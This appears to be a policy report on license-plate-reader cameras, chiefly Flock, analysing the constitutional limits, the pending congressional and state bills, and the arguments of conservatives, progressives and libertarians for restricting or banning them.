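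The Supreme Court has protected location records only under the Fourth Amendment. When a specific amendment covers a claim, the Court prefers to decide the claim under that amendment rather than under a general right to liberty. A claim based on Durbin's unnamed right is therefore unlikely to succeed if the warrant argument fails. State constitutions may offer more protection. California's lists privacy as a basic right, and the state's courts enforce it against private companies as well as the government.

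### Did the network need permission from Congress?

Senator Josh Hawley told Langley that Congress "never authorized the network your industry has built". That is true, but local police don't need its authorization. States have a general power to protect public safety, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. Police departments get their authority from state law and local governments, which can also take it away. Fortune (2026) reported that at least ten Arizona jurisdictions had dropped or restricted Flock in the year to late August. Kentucky's legislature regulated plate readers this year, and members of both parties now want to go further, according to WVXU's *Amid backlash, Kentucky lawmakers signal support for more Flock camera regulations* (2026).

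Federal agencies, by contrast, can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and only for purposes Congress allows. The FBI therefore needs legal authority for its planned purchase of plate data, though a general appropriation for investigations may well be enough.

A private company doesn't normally need permission to photograph a public street, and it may have a constitutional right to do so. Digital Recognition Network, a plate-scanning business that Motorola now owns, claimed that right when it challenged an Arkansas law restricting plate readers. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2015 without deciding whether the company had that right.

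The Constitution restrains governments, so drivers can usually bring constitutional claims against a company only if it acts for the state. Courts treat a company as acting for the state if officials compel its conduct or act jointly with it, or if it does a job that traditionally only governments did. Flock probably meets that standard when it runs cameras under a police contract. In the Baltimore case, the court treated the aerial surveillance as the police department's even though a private company flew the planes. A homeowners' association that buys cameras for its own gate is acting privately, though this could change if police choose the locations or pay for the equipment. Even if the association is acting privately, a driver could challenge what police do with its records, as people have done with data that phone companies and Google collected privately.

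Hawley's statement is better read as a political complaint. Crump (2026) makes the same complaint in *Of course Flock cameras are being attacked*: "Our elected representatives did not vote for this." Flock can answer that local officials approved many of the cameras, though no elected body voted on the national network.

### What Congress may tell local police

Congress cannot order the states to fix the problem. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers, because Congress may not make state officers carry out a federal program, a rule known as the ban on commandeering. Vladeck (2026), a law professor, defended the ban to senators in March, arguing in part that without it Congress could bypass the president by making states enforce laws that he won't. Congress therefore couldn't make sheriffs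 inspect shops' cameras for violations of a federal privacy law, or require state legislatures to pass privacy laws of their own.

Congress can, however, restrict what states do with their own data. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 stops state motor-vehicle departments from releasing drivers' personal information except for listed purposes, which include police work. South Carolina argued that this was commandeering. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld the act, reasoning that Congress was regulating the states as owners of databases, not requiring them to regulate their citizens. Because businesses buy and sell the information across state lines, Congress could act under its power over interstate commerce.

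Plate records are similar in both respects, since police own databases of them and Flock sells access to its network in 49 states. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power over Local Law Enforcement Reform* (2016) explains that laws under the commerce power must generally concern economic activity. A town that stored its own scans and never shared them would therefore be a harder case.

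*Condon* also leaves open whether Congress can impose rules on police alone. The 1994 act covered private resellers as well as states, and the Court didn't decide whether it had to. A limit on how long anyone may keep plate records, whether a town or a hardware store, would fit the precedent well. A warrant requirement for police alone fits less well, but Congress has required local police to get court orders for wiretaps since 1968 and for many phone and email records since 1986. Congress could follow the 1986 example and regulate Flock rather than the police, by forbidding the company to answer certain police searches without a warrant.

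Congress can also enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies most of the Bill of Rights to the states. *The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, argues that Congress should use this power, along with the commerce power, to regulate police directly. But courts require a law based on the Fourteenth Amendment power to be proportionate to a pattern of constitutional violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and Law Enforcement Reform* (2023). Most judges have found no violation in plate searches, so a broad law that relied on this power alone would be vulnerable.

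The traditional alternative is to attach conditions to federal grants. Congress may do this if it states the conditions clearly, if they relate to the purpose of the money, and if states remain genuinely free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) contrasts two cases on the last requirement. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a state that rejected a drinking age of 21 stood to lose 5 percent of certain highway funds, which was less than half a percent of its budget, and the Court called this mild encouragement. In 2012 the Court found coercion where states that refused to expand Medicaid could have lost all their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of most states' revenue. Conditions on police grants would probably meet the second and third requirements, since cameras are police equipment and the sums are much smaller. Highway money is less closely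 related to camera rules, but the Court has never struck down a condition for being too loosely related to the spending.

*Landor v. Louisiana*, a 2026 ruling, limits how Congress can enforce such conditions. A prisoner sought damages from individual prison officials under a law tied to federal funding. The Court rejected the claim because the state had accepted the conditions but the officials had not. A grant program therefore couldn't, by itself, let a stalked driver collect damages from the officer personally. Congress could encourage departments to have officers sign separate agreements accepting that liability.

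The Justice Department can impose the kind of oversight condition that Britt and Warnock requested only if Congress has authorized it to do so. A city that lost a grant over an unauthorized condition could challenge that condition in court.

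## What would the bills before Congress change?

Members of Congress had filed or promised at least nine bills on plate readers by November 10, 2026, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). None appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Most would restrict what federal agencies may do or what federal money may buy. Hawley's bill would set rules for local police departments, whose officers account for nearly all the known misuse.

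### Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act

Hawley announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30, a week after his hearing. Reports differ on whether he also introduced it that day. CBS News' headline, *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras*, says he did, as does Zeff (2026), in *Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold*. But the announcement on Hawley's *Press Releases* page says he "will introduce" the bill, and Hardin (2026), in *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act*, still used the future tense on October 4. Hawley's office presumably knew whether he had filed it, so he had probably only announced it. None of these accounts gives a bill number, and it isn't clear whether he has filed it since.

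Hawley's bill would require agencies to delete driver data after ten days, with exceptions for active investigations, according to Cox (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*. That limit is looser than Flock's current default of seven days for new police customers, but it would also bind the many existing customers who keep records for 30 days, and Flock could not lengthen it later. If all customers now kept records for 30 days, a ten-day limit would cut the stored sightings of the average registered vehicle from about 70 to about 23.

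Officers would need written approval before each search, and supervisors would have to audit searches routinely for warning signs, Smalley reports. The published summaries don't specify who would give the approval, which could determine how well the rule works. A sergeant who asks for the case number could stop a bad search, but a form that the officer fills in and the software accepts would add little to the search reason officers already enter. At two minutes per approval, a supervisor would have needed 500 hours, about a quarter of a full-time job, to handle the 15,000 searches that police in Fall River ran in 2025. Busy supervisors might start approving requests without reading them.

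The summaries do not mention a warrant. Hawley complained at his hearing that the network logs people without reasonable suspicion, but his bill, as summarized, would not require officers to have reasonable suspicion before searching it. Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice had told him at the same hearing that a warrant requirement was the bare minimum.

The bill would bar Flock and local governments from selling or sharing location data with anyone outside government. That would keep the data from insurers and data brokers and turn a promise in Flock's contracts into law. Police departments could apparently still share data with one another and with federal agencies, so National Lookup could continue and the FBI could go ahead with its planned purchase. Home Depot could also keep sending its scans to police. According to Smalley, the bill would also block access by "third-party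 vendors", though it presumably makes an exception for the company that stores the records.

Hawley's bill would also shield driver data from public-records requests, as Florida and Georgia already do. If "driver data" includes the audit logs, the public would lose access to the records in which reporters and residents have found much of the known misuse. The wording of this provision may therefore matter as much as the retention limit.

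The bill would also require companies to encrypt the data, store it only in the United States, and avoid hardware and software from foreign adversaries. Encryption does not stop a thief who logs in with a stolen police password. Multi-factor authentication usually does, but the summaries don't mention it. The bill would also ban facial recognition in the networks. Flock says it does not use facial recognition, and the ban might not cover FreeForm searches, which can find a person by clothing or tattoos without identifying a face.

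### The Ban Flock Act

On October 2, Senators Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York released a bill that would go much further. It would ban federal agencies from using plate readers and "block federal funding from state and local governments that use this technology", according to Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026).

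Despite its name, the bill would let local governments and private owners legally keep their cameras, according to Ludwig (2026) in *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*. But a state or local government would lose financial assistance from several federal departments unless it had a law or policy prohibiting plate readers. The departments include Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Health and Human Services. Toll cameras would be exempt.

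For many cities, this would have nearly the same effect as a ban, because few mayors would give up federal money for roads and housing to keep their cameras. The median agency in the Mourtgos and Adams study had 23 cameras after a year, which would cost less than $70,000 at Wheeler's estimated price.

The same breadth makes the bill vulnerable in court. The Department of Health and Human Services pays for Medicaid, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money. If the bill's cutoff includes Medicaid, states would have a strong argument that it coerces them. The sponsors could avoid most of that problem by exempting Medicaid.

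The bill also provides that Congress could later replace the ban with a law letting police use the cameras for a specific purpose, with privacy restrictions that include deleting data after 48 hours. At Flock's current scanning rate, police would then have four or five sightings of the average vehicle on file. Congress could pass such a law without this clause, so the clause mainly suggests what the sponsors might accept.

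The bill would let people sue the federal government if its use of plate readers violated their rights. Because the bill would also end federal use, these suits would mostly serve to enforce that ban. They would not help someone if a local police officer had been tracking her car.

### Warrants and money in the House

Several House members want to restrict federal agents' access to local cameras. Congressman Keith Self (2026), a Texas Republican, introduced the PRIVACY Act on July 15. The bill would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before searching data from state and local surveillance systems. Agencies could keep the data they obtained for up to 30 days, or longer if it became evidence or a court allowed it. The bill would also bar most federal spending on such systems.

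On July 21 Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, filed the Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act (H.R. 9800). It would forbid federal agencies to buy or run plate readers, or to access those that others run. According to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* (2026), an agency that obtained data anyway would have to delete it within 30 days and could not use it in court. The rule on evidence may be the strongest part of the bill, because agents would gain little from breaking the ban if prosecutors couldn't use what they found.

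Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, filed H.R. 10606, the FLAFO Act, on September 24. It would require federal agencies to get a warrant before accessing networked systems, but Focal News lists exceptions for certain defense and security agencies, missing persons, and emergencies such as terrorism.

Any of these three bills would seriously limit the FBI's plan to buy nationwide access. They might do less to limit searches that local police run as favors to federal agents. If an immigration agent asks a local officer to look up a plate, the officer runs the search, so a court would have to decide whether the agent had "accessed" the data. Congress could close this gap by covering searches run at a federal agency's request.

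The Flock-Off Act, H.R. 10221, would stop federal funds from paying for plate readers or biometric cameras, including subscriptions, cloud storage and data-sharing arrangements. It would apply to every company's cameras, according to Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems*. The bill comes from two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is an original cosponsor.

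Massie said the bill "withholds federal money from municipalities and police departments that deploy Flock cameras". The summary in Congressman Eric Burlison's *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation to Defund Surveillance State Cameras* (2026) describes a narrower bill, under which state and local recipients would have to stop operating *federally funded* systems within 180 days or lose money under the relevant program, and repay anything they had misspent. On that reading, a town that bought its cameras with local taxes could keep both the cameras and its grants. Toll cameras would be exempt, as would cameras within a mile of the northern and southern borders used to detect smuggling, trafficking and unlawful entry.

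The proposal closest to a ban was an amendment to the highway bill from Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chuy García, an Illinois Democrat. It would have let cities and states use plate readers only for tolls, according to the ACLU's *Letter to Congress in Support of Amendment* (2026). The House transportation committee blocked it in May, before Hawley began his inquiry.

### A model law and two state bills

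The Institute for Justice wrote its model law for states and towns. The law would require a warrant for records more than 24 hours old. Whitney wants Congress to make police grants conditional on such limits. This would restrict towns less than the Ban Flock Act would, because police could keep the cameras.

Colorado legislators took a similar approach in Senate Bill 26-70. Police would need a warrant if more than three days had passed since the crime they were investigating, Colorado Newsline reports. The bill would also prevent most sharing with agencies in other states, ban the sale of historical data, require audits and set a 30-day retention limit, with an exception for active investigations. Colorado's three-day limit depends on when the crime happened, while the institute's 24-hour limit depends on the age of the record. An officer investigating yesterday's burglary could look back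 a month without a warrant under the Colorado bill, but only a day under the institute's model.

Michigan state senator Jim Runestad, a Republican, has proposed requiring local police to delete data after 14 days and to get a warrant for anything other than active criminal investigations and missing-persons cases, according to Michigan Public's *Bipartisan push grows for stricter rules on license plate reader cameras*. Police say they mostly use the cameras for criminal investigations, so the warrant requirement would leave most searches unchanged. It may mainly help prosecutors charge officers who snoop, by making other warrantless uses clearly unlawful. Michigan Democrats had already introduced two similar bills in the state House.

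The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), also written for states, would let police ask for particular records to be preserved so that they aren't deleted before a judge rules. The request would lapse if police didn't apply for a court order within seven days or if the judge refused. The bill would also require a warrant for plate data that private companies collect, so police couldn't avoid the rules by using a hardware store's cameras.

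The table compares the main proposals. A dash means that the published summaries describe no such rule.

| Proposal | Warrant | Retention | Sharing | Federal money | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | — (written approval) | 10 days, longer for active investigations | None outside government | — | — |
| Ban Flock Act (Sanders, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez) | — (federal use banned) | 48 hours, if Congress later permits a use | No federal use of the data | Only for governments that prohibit the cameras | Suits against the federal government |
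| PRIVACY Act (Self) | For federal searches | 30 days for data obtained with a warrant | — | None to buy or install, with exceptions | — |
| H.R. 9800 (Burchett) | — (federal access banned) | 30 days for data federal agencies obtain | No federal access | None for the systems | Data excluded from court |
| H.R. 10221 (Massie, Burlison) | — | — | No federal money for data-sharing deals | None for the systems, with exceptions | Repayment to the Treasury |
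| Institute for Justice model | For records over 24 hours old, with exceptions | Limited | Limited | — | — |
| Colorado SB 26-70 | From 72 hours after the crime | 30 days, longer for active investigations | Mostly barred outside the state | — | — |
| Michigan (Runestad) | Except for active criminal and missing-persons cases | 14 days | — | — | — |

The table lists almost no remedies. Only the Ban Flock Act is described as letting people sue, and those suits would not be against local or state police.

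### Three cases

Hawley's bill would have worked best against the Milwaukee officer who allegedly looked up his girlfriend's car 124 times, typing "investigation" each time. A supervisor who had to approve every search would probably have asked about the case long before the 124th. If the supervisor had approved every search without checking, a routine audit could still have caught the officer, because the same plate kept appearing in the log. The ten-day limit would have made little difference to someone who searched so often.

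The institute's model would have protected her only in part. Its warrant requirement would have kept the officer from pulling up weeks of her movements, but its exemption for the past 24 hours could have let him check every day where she had been. Congress or a state could require warrants for those records too, though that would slow urgent searches. Regular audits would be a way to catch him with less delay to those searches. The Ban Flock Act would have helped if Milwaukee had given up its cameras to keep its federal grants.

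None of the safeguards would clearly have helped Lindsey Isaacs, the Florida woman whom police jailed after a camera correctly recorded her car near a fatal crash. A supervisor would surely have approved a search for a car that had fled the crash. The institute's model would have required a warrant only if troopers searched more than a day later, and a judge would probably have granted one because they knew the place, the time and the type of car. Hawley's ten-day limit exempts active investigations such as this one.

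Without Florida's cameras, troopers would have had no record of her car on that road, though what deputies took for crash damage on her Durango might still have led to her arrest. Neither Senate bill's published summary mentions a duty to tell the judge about evidence pointing to another car, which is the rule that would have helped her most directly.

Deleting records can also hurt innocent people. Police jailed Hugo Parra for an attempted carjacking in San Diego, but Flock's record placed the car he was riding in five miles away. If that record had been deleted after ten days, or had never existed, he would have had one less way to prove that he wasn't there. Hawley's exception for active investigations would protect such evidence only if it covered records that help the suspect, and only if somebody saved them in time.

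The institute's warrant rule would have made the most difference to Freddie Alaniz, the Oklahoma deputy who obtained a month of Melisa Kyle's travel records after noticing her California plate. A lane change without a signal would not have given him probable cause to examine four weeks of her driving. Hawley's bill would have left him only the last ten days of records. If the 50 sightings were spread evenly, he would still have had about 17, enough to show a trip across several states. A supervisor might have refused the request, but one who favored drug stops could well have approved it.

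Colorado's rule might have allowed the whole search, because Alaniz entered "traffic violation" as a reason and a violation that had just happened would be well within 72 hours. Colorado's limits on sharing would have kept most of the state's own cameras out of his results, but not cameras in other states. The Ban Flock Act's effect would have depended on how many towns along her route had given up their cameras.

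All three cases involved local or state officers, so the House bills' restrictions on federal agents would have made no difference. A cutoff of camera funding would have mattered only if federal money had paid for the cameras used in those cases. The bills address a different danger, that federal agencies will watch people across the country through a network they didn't build.

### A ban or safeguards?

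Chad Marlow of the ACLU says a ban is "the only way" to keep people fully safe from plate readers. Smalley reports that Marlow welcomed both Senate bills but wants Congress to agree on one that prohibits the cameras. His main reason is that collecting the data does harm even if no officer misuses it. In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026), he gives the example of a person with a drinking problem who wants to attend an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting at a church every Tuesday but stays home, knowing that a camera will record the car at the same time each week.

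An audit would not help this person, who could be afraid even if everyone followed the rules. A warrant requirement might help somewhat, if the person knew about it and trusted it. Hawley's ban on private sharing would address Marlow's further worry that an insurer could learn of the meetings and raise its rates. But the example is hypothetical, and Marlow gives no figure for how many people change their plans because of the cameras. If very few do, the case for a ban depends much more on the risk of abuse.

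Marlow also argues that safeguards have to work against the industry's business model. He says investors funded plate readers because they expected large profits, which require more cameras, longer retention and more sharing. AI then made it easy to find patterns in more records than human reviewers could have read. These incentives are a good reason not to rely on companies' promises. When Flock paused its federal pilot programs in August 2025, Michael Soyfer said in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) that the change "will do very little". Marlow's argument has less force against a statute, since a company can't repeal a law under pressure from investors.

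The ACLU would accept some use of the cameras. Its *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) makes it unlawful for a city to use plate readers, then lists exceptions. The bill defines one category of data by place (a particular camera or an area of no more than one square mile) and time (no more than 48 hours). A search within those limits would resemble the one in Aurora, where detectives knew the place and time of a shooting but not the plate. Supporters of a ban and supporters of a warrant therefore disagree less about what police should be able to do than about whether the law should forbid or permit uses that legislators didn't foresee.

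Hawley describes his bill as a set of "basic safeguards". Steube, who wants stricter limits on federal agencies, gave Focal News the usual reason for not banning the cameras, which is that police clearly need to be able to use them when someone has committed a real crime. The cameras probably also reduce car theft modestly. A ban would end that benefit, but requiring a warrant for past records would not affect stolen-car alerts.

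Flock says it wants rules too. It told Hawley in a letter that Congress should create a federal framework, and a spokesperson told Michigan Public that it favors "common-sense regulation" that keeps the cameras useful to police. But the company has been less enthusiastic about particular bills, and it sought changes to Colorado's. Almost all of that bill's opponents in committee came from law enforcement. Ron Wiles, who heads Michigan's association of police chiefs, accepts that some oversight may be warranted but warns against rules that "render an effective tool totally ineffective".

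It is unclear from the published summaries whether Hawley's bill would override stricter state laws. Illinois forbids its police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, and Virginia keeps its data inside the state. If the bill sets a minimum standard, those laws would stand and residents of states with weaker laws would gain protection. If it sets a single national standard, some drivers could lose protection they already have, and Flock would gain a more predictable market.

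The evidence so far makes a good case for safeguards if they include a warrant requirement. Hawley's audits would catch officers like the one in Milwaukee, and the institute's warrant rule would stop searches like the one in Oklahoma. Neither bill does both well, but Congress could combine them. People who think the government should not hold such records at all will still prefer a ban, because auditing cannot address that objection.

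### Where the bills stand

The Flock-Off Act is before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to PolicySoup's *Flock-Off Act* (2026). The bills by Self, Burchett and Steube are also before the House. There is no sign that any of these bills, or either Senate bill, has received a committee vote.

The bills have little time left, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any that have not become law. Smalley reported in October that observers thought legislation on the cameras had a real chance of passing, but that leaders might not make time for it in the session after the elections. A law in 2027 is more plausible, and its sponsors could start from the existing drafts.

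Colorado's bill passed the state Senate Judiciary Committee 5–2, with one Republican and one Democrat against, and moved to the Appropriations Committee. Runestad has introduced his bill in Michigan, where more than 180 police agencies use plate readers. Wiles complained that everyone in Michigan says rules are needed, "but no one is working together on it".

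## Why do conservatives, progressives and libertarians oppose the cameras together?

On August 26, 2026, Tempe, Arizona, where about 63 percent of voters back Democrats, switched off its Flock cameras. Three hours later, Cave Creek, a Republican-leaning town nearby, did the same. That day in Washington, Hawley opened his investigation, and within hours Sanders promised a bill against the company, according to *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026).

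The two towns had different reasons. Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse, and Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police, but he thought "the risk of misuse is too great". Cave Creek's officials objected mainly that outside agencies could search the town's records, so the town could not guarantee residents' privacy once it shared the data. Opponents in Congress and advocacy groups also disagree about what is wrong with the cameras.

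### Hawley's record on technology companies

Hawley wrote in his August op-ed for The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, that the public should set the rules for drivers' data through law rather than leave them to "venture capital funds, AI executives, or big tech companies".

Hawley has made this kind of argument for years. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), a release from his Senate office, lists five principles. Two would let people sue companies whose AI harms them and require companies to get consent before collecting sensitive personal data. The other three would set age limits, block trade in AI technology with China, and require licenses for companies that develop generative AI.

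In July 2025, Sen. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue anyone who uses or sells their personal data without clear consent, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). That October they introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companion chatbots to minors and require them to check users' ages. On August 4, 2026, three weeks before he wrote to Flock, Hawley held a hearing on surveillance pricing, the practice of setting prices based on each customer's data. His office called it exploitative.

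Political writers often call Hawley a right-wing populist, which in his case means that he distrusts large companies and is ready to regulate them, but strongly supports the police. A more traditional pro-business Republican would also support the police but would probably object to licensing a whole industry. Flock is awkward for a populist like Hawley because it is a venture-funded AI company whose main customers are police departments.

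Hawley deals with this by mainly criticizing the company and the lack of federal rules. Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance* (2026) quotes him telling Langley that cases of officers stalking partners "reveal the woeful lack of safeguards in these systems". A critic of the police might have blamed the officers. In the op-ed, Hawley was careful to add that James Otis, his colonial hero, "never argued against law enforcement". He also wrote, "I want police to have the tools they need," and mentioned stolen cars, missing children and fleeing criminals.

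Hawley's support for police probably explains much of his preference for safeguards over a ban. Audits and written approvals let police keep the cameras. They might also keep supervision inside the department, whereas a warrant requirement would let a judge overrule the police. Hawley may also think a milder bill is more likely to pass.

His earlier proposals were tougher on companies. The 2025 bill depends on consent. Drivers don't consent to a roadside camera by passing it, so applying the same rule to plate readers would leave little of Flock's network. Both the 2023 principles and the 2025 bill would let people sue. The summaries of the Stop Flock Abuse Act mention neither consent nor lawsuits.

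Other Republicans have different reasons for taking up the issue. In August The Washington Times found that most of the lawmakers who had introduced or promised limits on plate readers were Republicans. Rep. Thomas Massie, who leans libertarian, objects to federal "security" grants for police departments that have "gone beyond the pale", according to his office's *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce the "Flock-Off Act" to Defund Surveillance State Cameras*. Senators who want to regulate AI companies don't all oppose plate readers. Katie Britt cosponsored the GUARD Act but came closest to defending the cameras at Hawley's hearing.

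### Sanders, the ACLU and immigration enforcement

When Sanders announced the Ban Flock Act, he warned of "a surveillance state where a handful of AI oligarchs profit" by giving the government power to track everyone, Smalley reports. Hawley might agree with most of that warning, but he would let police keep this power under tighter rules, while Sanders fears the government having it at all. In his August statement, Sanders said the system risked pushing the country into totalitarianism and that newer technology can match pictures of people and vehicles against databases of phone numbers, relatives and court records.

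Progressives also argue that companies help police get around legal limits. The ACLU of Maine points to the Privacy Act, which Congress passed in the 1970s to stop federal agencies from building files on people they didn't suspect of a crime. Data brokers now compile similar files and sell them to law enforcement, and the ACLU of Maine says Flock automates this workaround by linking plate records with brokers' data. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) describes Flock as one example of governments "deputizing private companies for surveillance".

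In remarks excerpted in Grabien's *AOC*, Ocasio-Cortez complained about "sweetheart contracts" between Flock and local police that nobody properly vetted. She did not name a contract in the excerpt.

Many progressive groups object most to the cameras' use in immigration enforcement. Demand Progress, which is collecting signatures for a ban, says Flock's data helps ICE carry out deportations and that police have used the cameras to target protesters. Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, opened their own investigation of Flock before Hawley did, but as members of the House minority they could not issue subpoenas. Krishnamoorthi's office said police had used the system to track women across state lines after abortions, and to enforce immigration law in places that bar their police from helping with it.

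These concerns help explain why progressives are less satisfied with audits than Hawley is. A supervisor who reads the log can catch an officer stalking an ex-girlfriend, because that breaks the department's rules. But those rules may allow an officer to look up a car for ICE, and a supervisor in a state that cooperates with ICE would have no reason to object.

Progressives also worry about software that flags people as suspicious. The ACLU says Flock now appears to analyze driving patterns for signs of organized crime, which would go well beyond helping police find a car they are already looking for. *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection has a similar system, which uses AI to scan plate-reader data for suspicious journeys. Agents have stopped, searched and sometimes arrested the drivers it flagged. The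 system might flag a driver for taking a back road or traveling at an odd hour. Laperruque argues that Flock's seven-day retention period would do nothing to prevent this.

Not everyone on the left wants the cameras gone. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, wrote that some Americans will weigh privacy against safety and decide they want their police to have plate readers. He called such disagreement "inevitable in a democratic society". He was responding to a December 2025 email in which Langley told police customers that they and Flock were "under coordinated attack". Fortune (2026) reported that the ACLU called Flock's shorter retention period "a step in the right direction" but described the company's other August changes as "retreads". San Francisco's Democratic leaders have promoted their Flock cameras in press releases, and one Democrat on a Colorado Senate committee voted against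 that state's bill.

### The Cato Institute's argument

In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published *The Digital Panopticon* (Fox, 2026). It is a reply to "In Defense of Flock", an essay in The Atlantic by Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. *The Digital Panopticon* begins by conceding Lehman's main point about crime, that people are less likely to commit crimes if they expect to be caught.

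Fox then asks whether Lehman would want a police camera pointed at his own front door. It would deter burglars, but it would also record every delivery and show when his children left for school. Fox argues that a free society has to accept some risk, because if preventing crime could justify any amount of surveillance, it could also justify locking everyone up.

This shows that crime prevention can't be the only consideration, but few of Flock's defenders think it is. Lehman himself contrasts American oversight with surveillance in China. A camera on a main road also reveals less than one aimed at a front door. Still, Fox can make his argument without having to show that the cameras fail to reduce crime.

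Fox next addresses the claim that cameras are fairer than traffic stops because software has no prejudices, which is the argument for Flock most likely to appeal to progressives. He replies that software makes its own mistakes, and that police act on them with guns drawn.

His examples are poorly chosen. He blames misreads for Kyle Dausman's traffic stops, which began with a clerk's typing error. He also cites Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in jail because of facial recognition, which is a different technology. Roseville's 1,011 misreads, which he mentions only indirectly, would have been much better evidence.

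Fox sees little value in audit logs because they record abuse after it happens and don't prevent it. He also thinks local camera systems will keep merging into a national one unless a law stops them.

He blames the vendor, the cities that buy the cameras and the officers who act on unchecked alerts, and he wants "every link in the chain" held accountable for mistakes. He wants Congress to let victims of camera errors sue vendors in federal court, and he says courts should not accept an unverified alert as proof that an officer acted in good faith. He praises the bills that would cut federal money and the cities that have dropped Flock, but he would rather see the company brought down by firm enforcement of the Fourth Amendment than by a law written about plate readers.

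Under Fox's proposal, Brandon Upchurch, the Toledo driver whom police jailed after a license-plate misread, could have sued Flock as well as the police. If Flock expected such lawsuits, it would have a reason to send alerts only for more certain matches, which would mean fewer wrongful stops but more missed stolen cars. The proposal would probably not help Lindsey Isaacs, whose case involved no misread.

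Matthew Cavedon, who directs Cato's Project on Criminal Justice, is more resigned to the cameras than Fox is. "Flock is a fact," he said in the Harvard Ash Center podcast *Flock Cameras, Privacy, and Democracy in the New Surveillance State*. He doesn't expect a national debate over abolishing the cameras and thinks each community should decide for itself.

Cavedon would regulate what the cameras record, how long anyone keeps the records and who can look at them. Police could watch live cameras in an emergency, or where nobody would object to an officer standing and watching. They would need a warrant to look at past movements, except in emergencies such as a kidnapping. The best outcome he could imagine was a warrant requirement, a 30-day limit on most records and independent control over access. He said even that was "still just not that great", because judges sign many warrants on flimsy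 evidence.

Cavedon's 30-day limit is three times as long as the one in Hawley's bill. He seems less worried about police keeping the records than about police reading them without a judge's permission. Hawley's bill apparently would not involve a judge.

Cavedon is concerned about where pictures from private cameras go next, though he did not suggest forbidding a shop to film its own parking lot. Walmart, for example, might share its pictures with local police, who might share them with the FBI or ICE, each under a separate agreement. He called the result "a leaky sieve" and said that even mapping the agreements is hard. If private businesses can keep collecting whatever they like, privacy depends heavily on how strictly the law limits what police may obtain from them.

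Cavedon's complaint about public contracts resembles Ocasio-Cortez's. He said officials agreed to buy simple plate readers, and software updates later made the cameras far more powerful, sometimes under the same agreement. In South Carolina, where he lives, the head of the transportation department said it had never approved the state police's camera network, although state law requires its permission. The state police kept the records for three years. Cavedon said residents can't easily hold anyone to account when they don't know which office to complain to.

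He also wants to abolish qualified immunity, a rule that protects officials from lawsuits unless an earlier case clearly established that what they did was illegal. Often no earlier case covers a new technology, and by the time a court decides one, police may be using a different tool.

Cavedon sometimes overstates what the cameras do. He called them "people readers" and said an officer could upload a man's photograph and find every car the man had been seen in. Flock denies using facial recognition, and Cavedon offered no evidence that it does.

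### Reason and the Institute for Justice

The libertarian magazine Reason focuses on police searching without a warrant. Jacob Sullum wrote there that the Oklahoma deputy who looked up Melisa Kyle's car had acted on "at best a hunch and probably closer to idle curiosity". He had complained in August, in *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026), that Americans were only starting to recognize the danger.

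The magazine's publisher, the Reason Foundation, disputes the evidence on crime. Lehman had cited a 2013 experiment as a sign that plate readers may reduce drug crime. The experiment compared officers who patrolled with readers to officers who patrolled the same way but checked plates by hand. Drug crime fell on the routes with readers in the weeks afterwards, but it rose on the other routes, so some of it may have moved. Car thefts fell where officers had checked plates by hand but not where they had used readers.

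This reply is more practical than Fox's, but it depends on the evidence for the cameras remaining weak. The newer studies suggest a modest reduction in car theft. If better studies found a large reduction, the Reason Foundation, unlike Fox, would have to change its argument.

The Institute for Justice works more through lawsuits and local governments. It has sued cities over the cameras and could continue to do so without a new right to sue vendors. The Institute for Justice (2025) said it had persuaded an Arkansas city to move a camera that photographed a family's driveway every time a car went by. It also advised activists in Scarsdale, New York, a village that gave up its contract. Since August 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) has kept a database of local governments that have canceled plate-reader contracts or let them expire.

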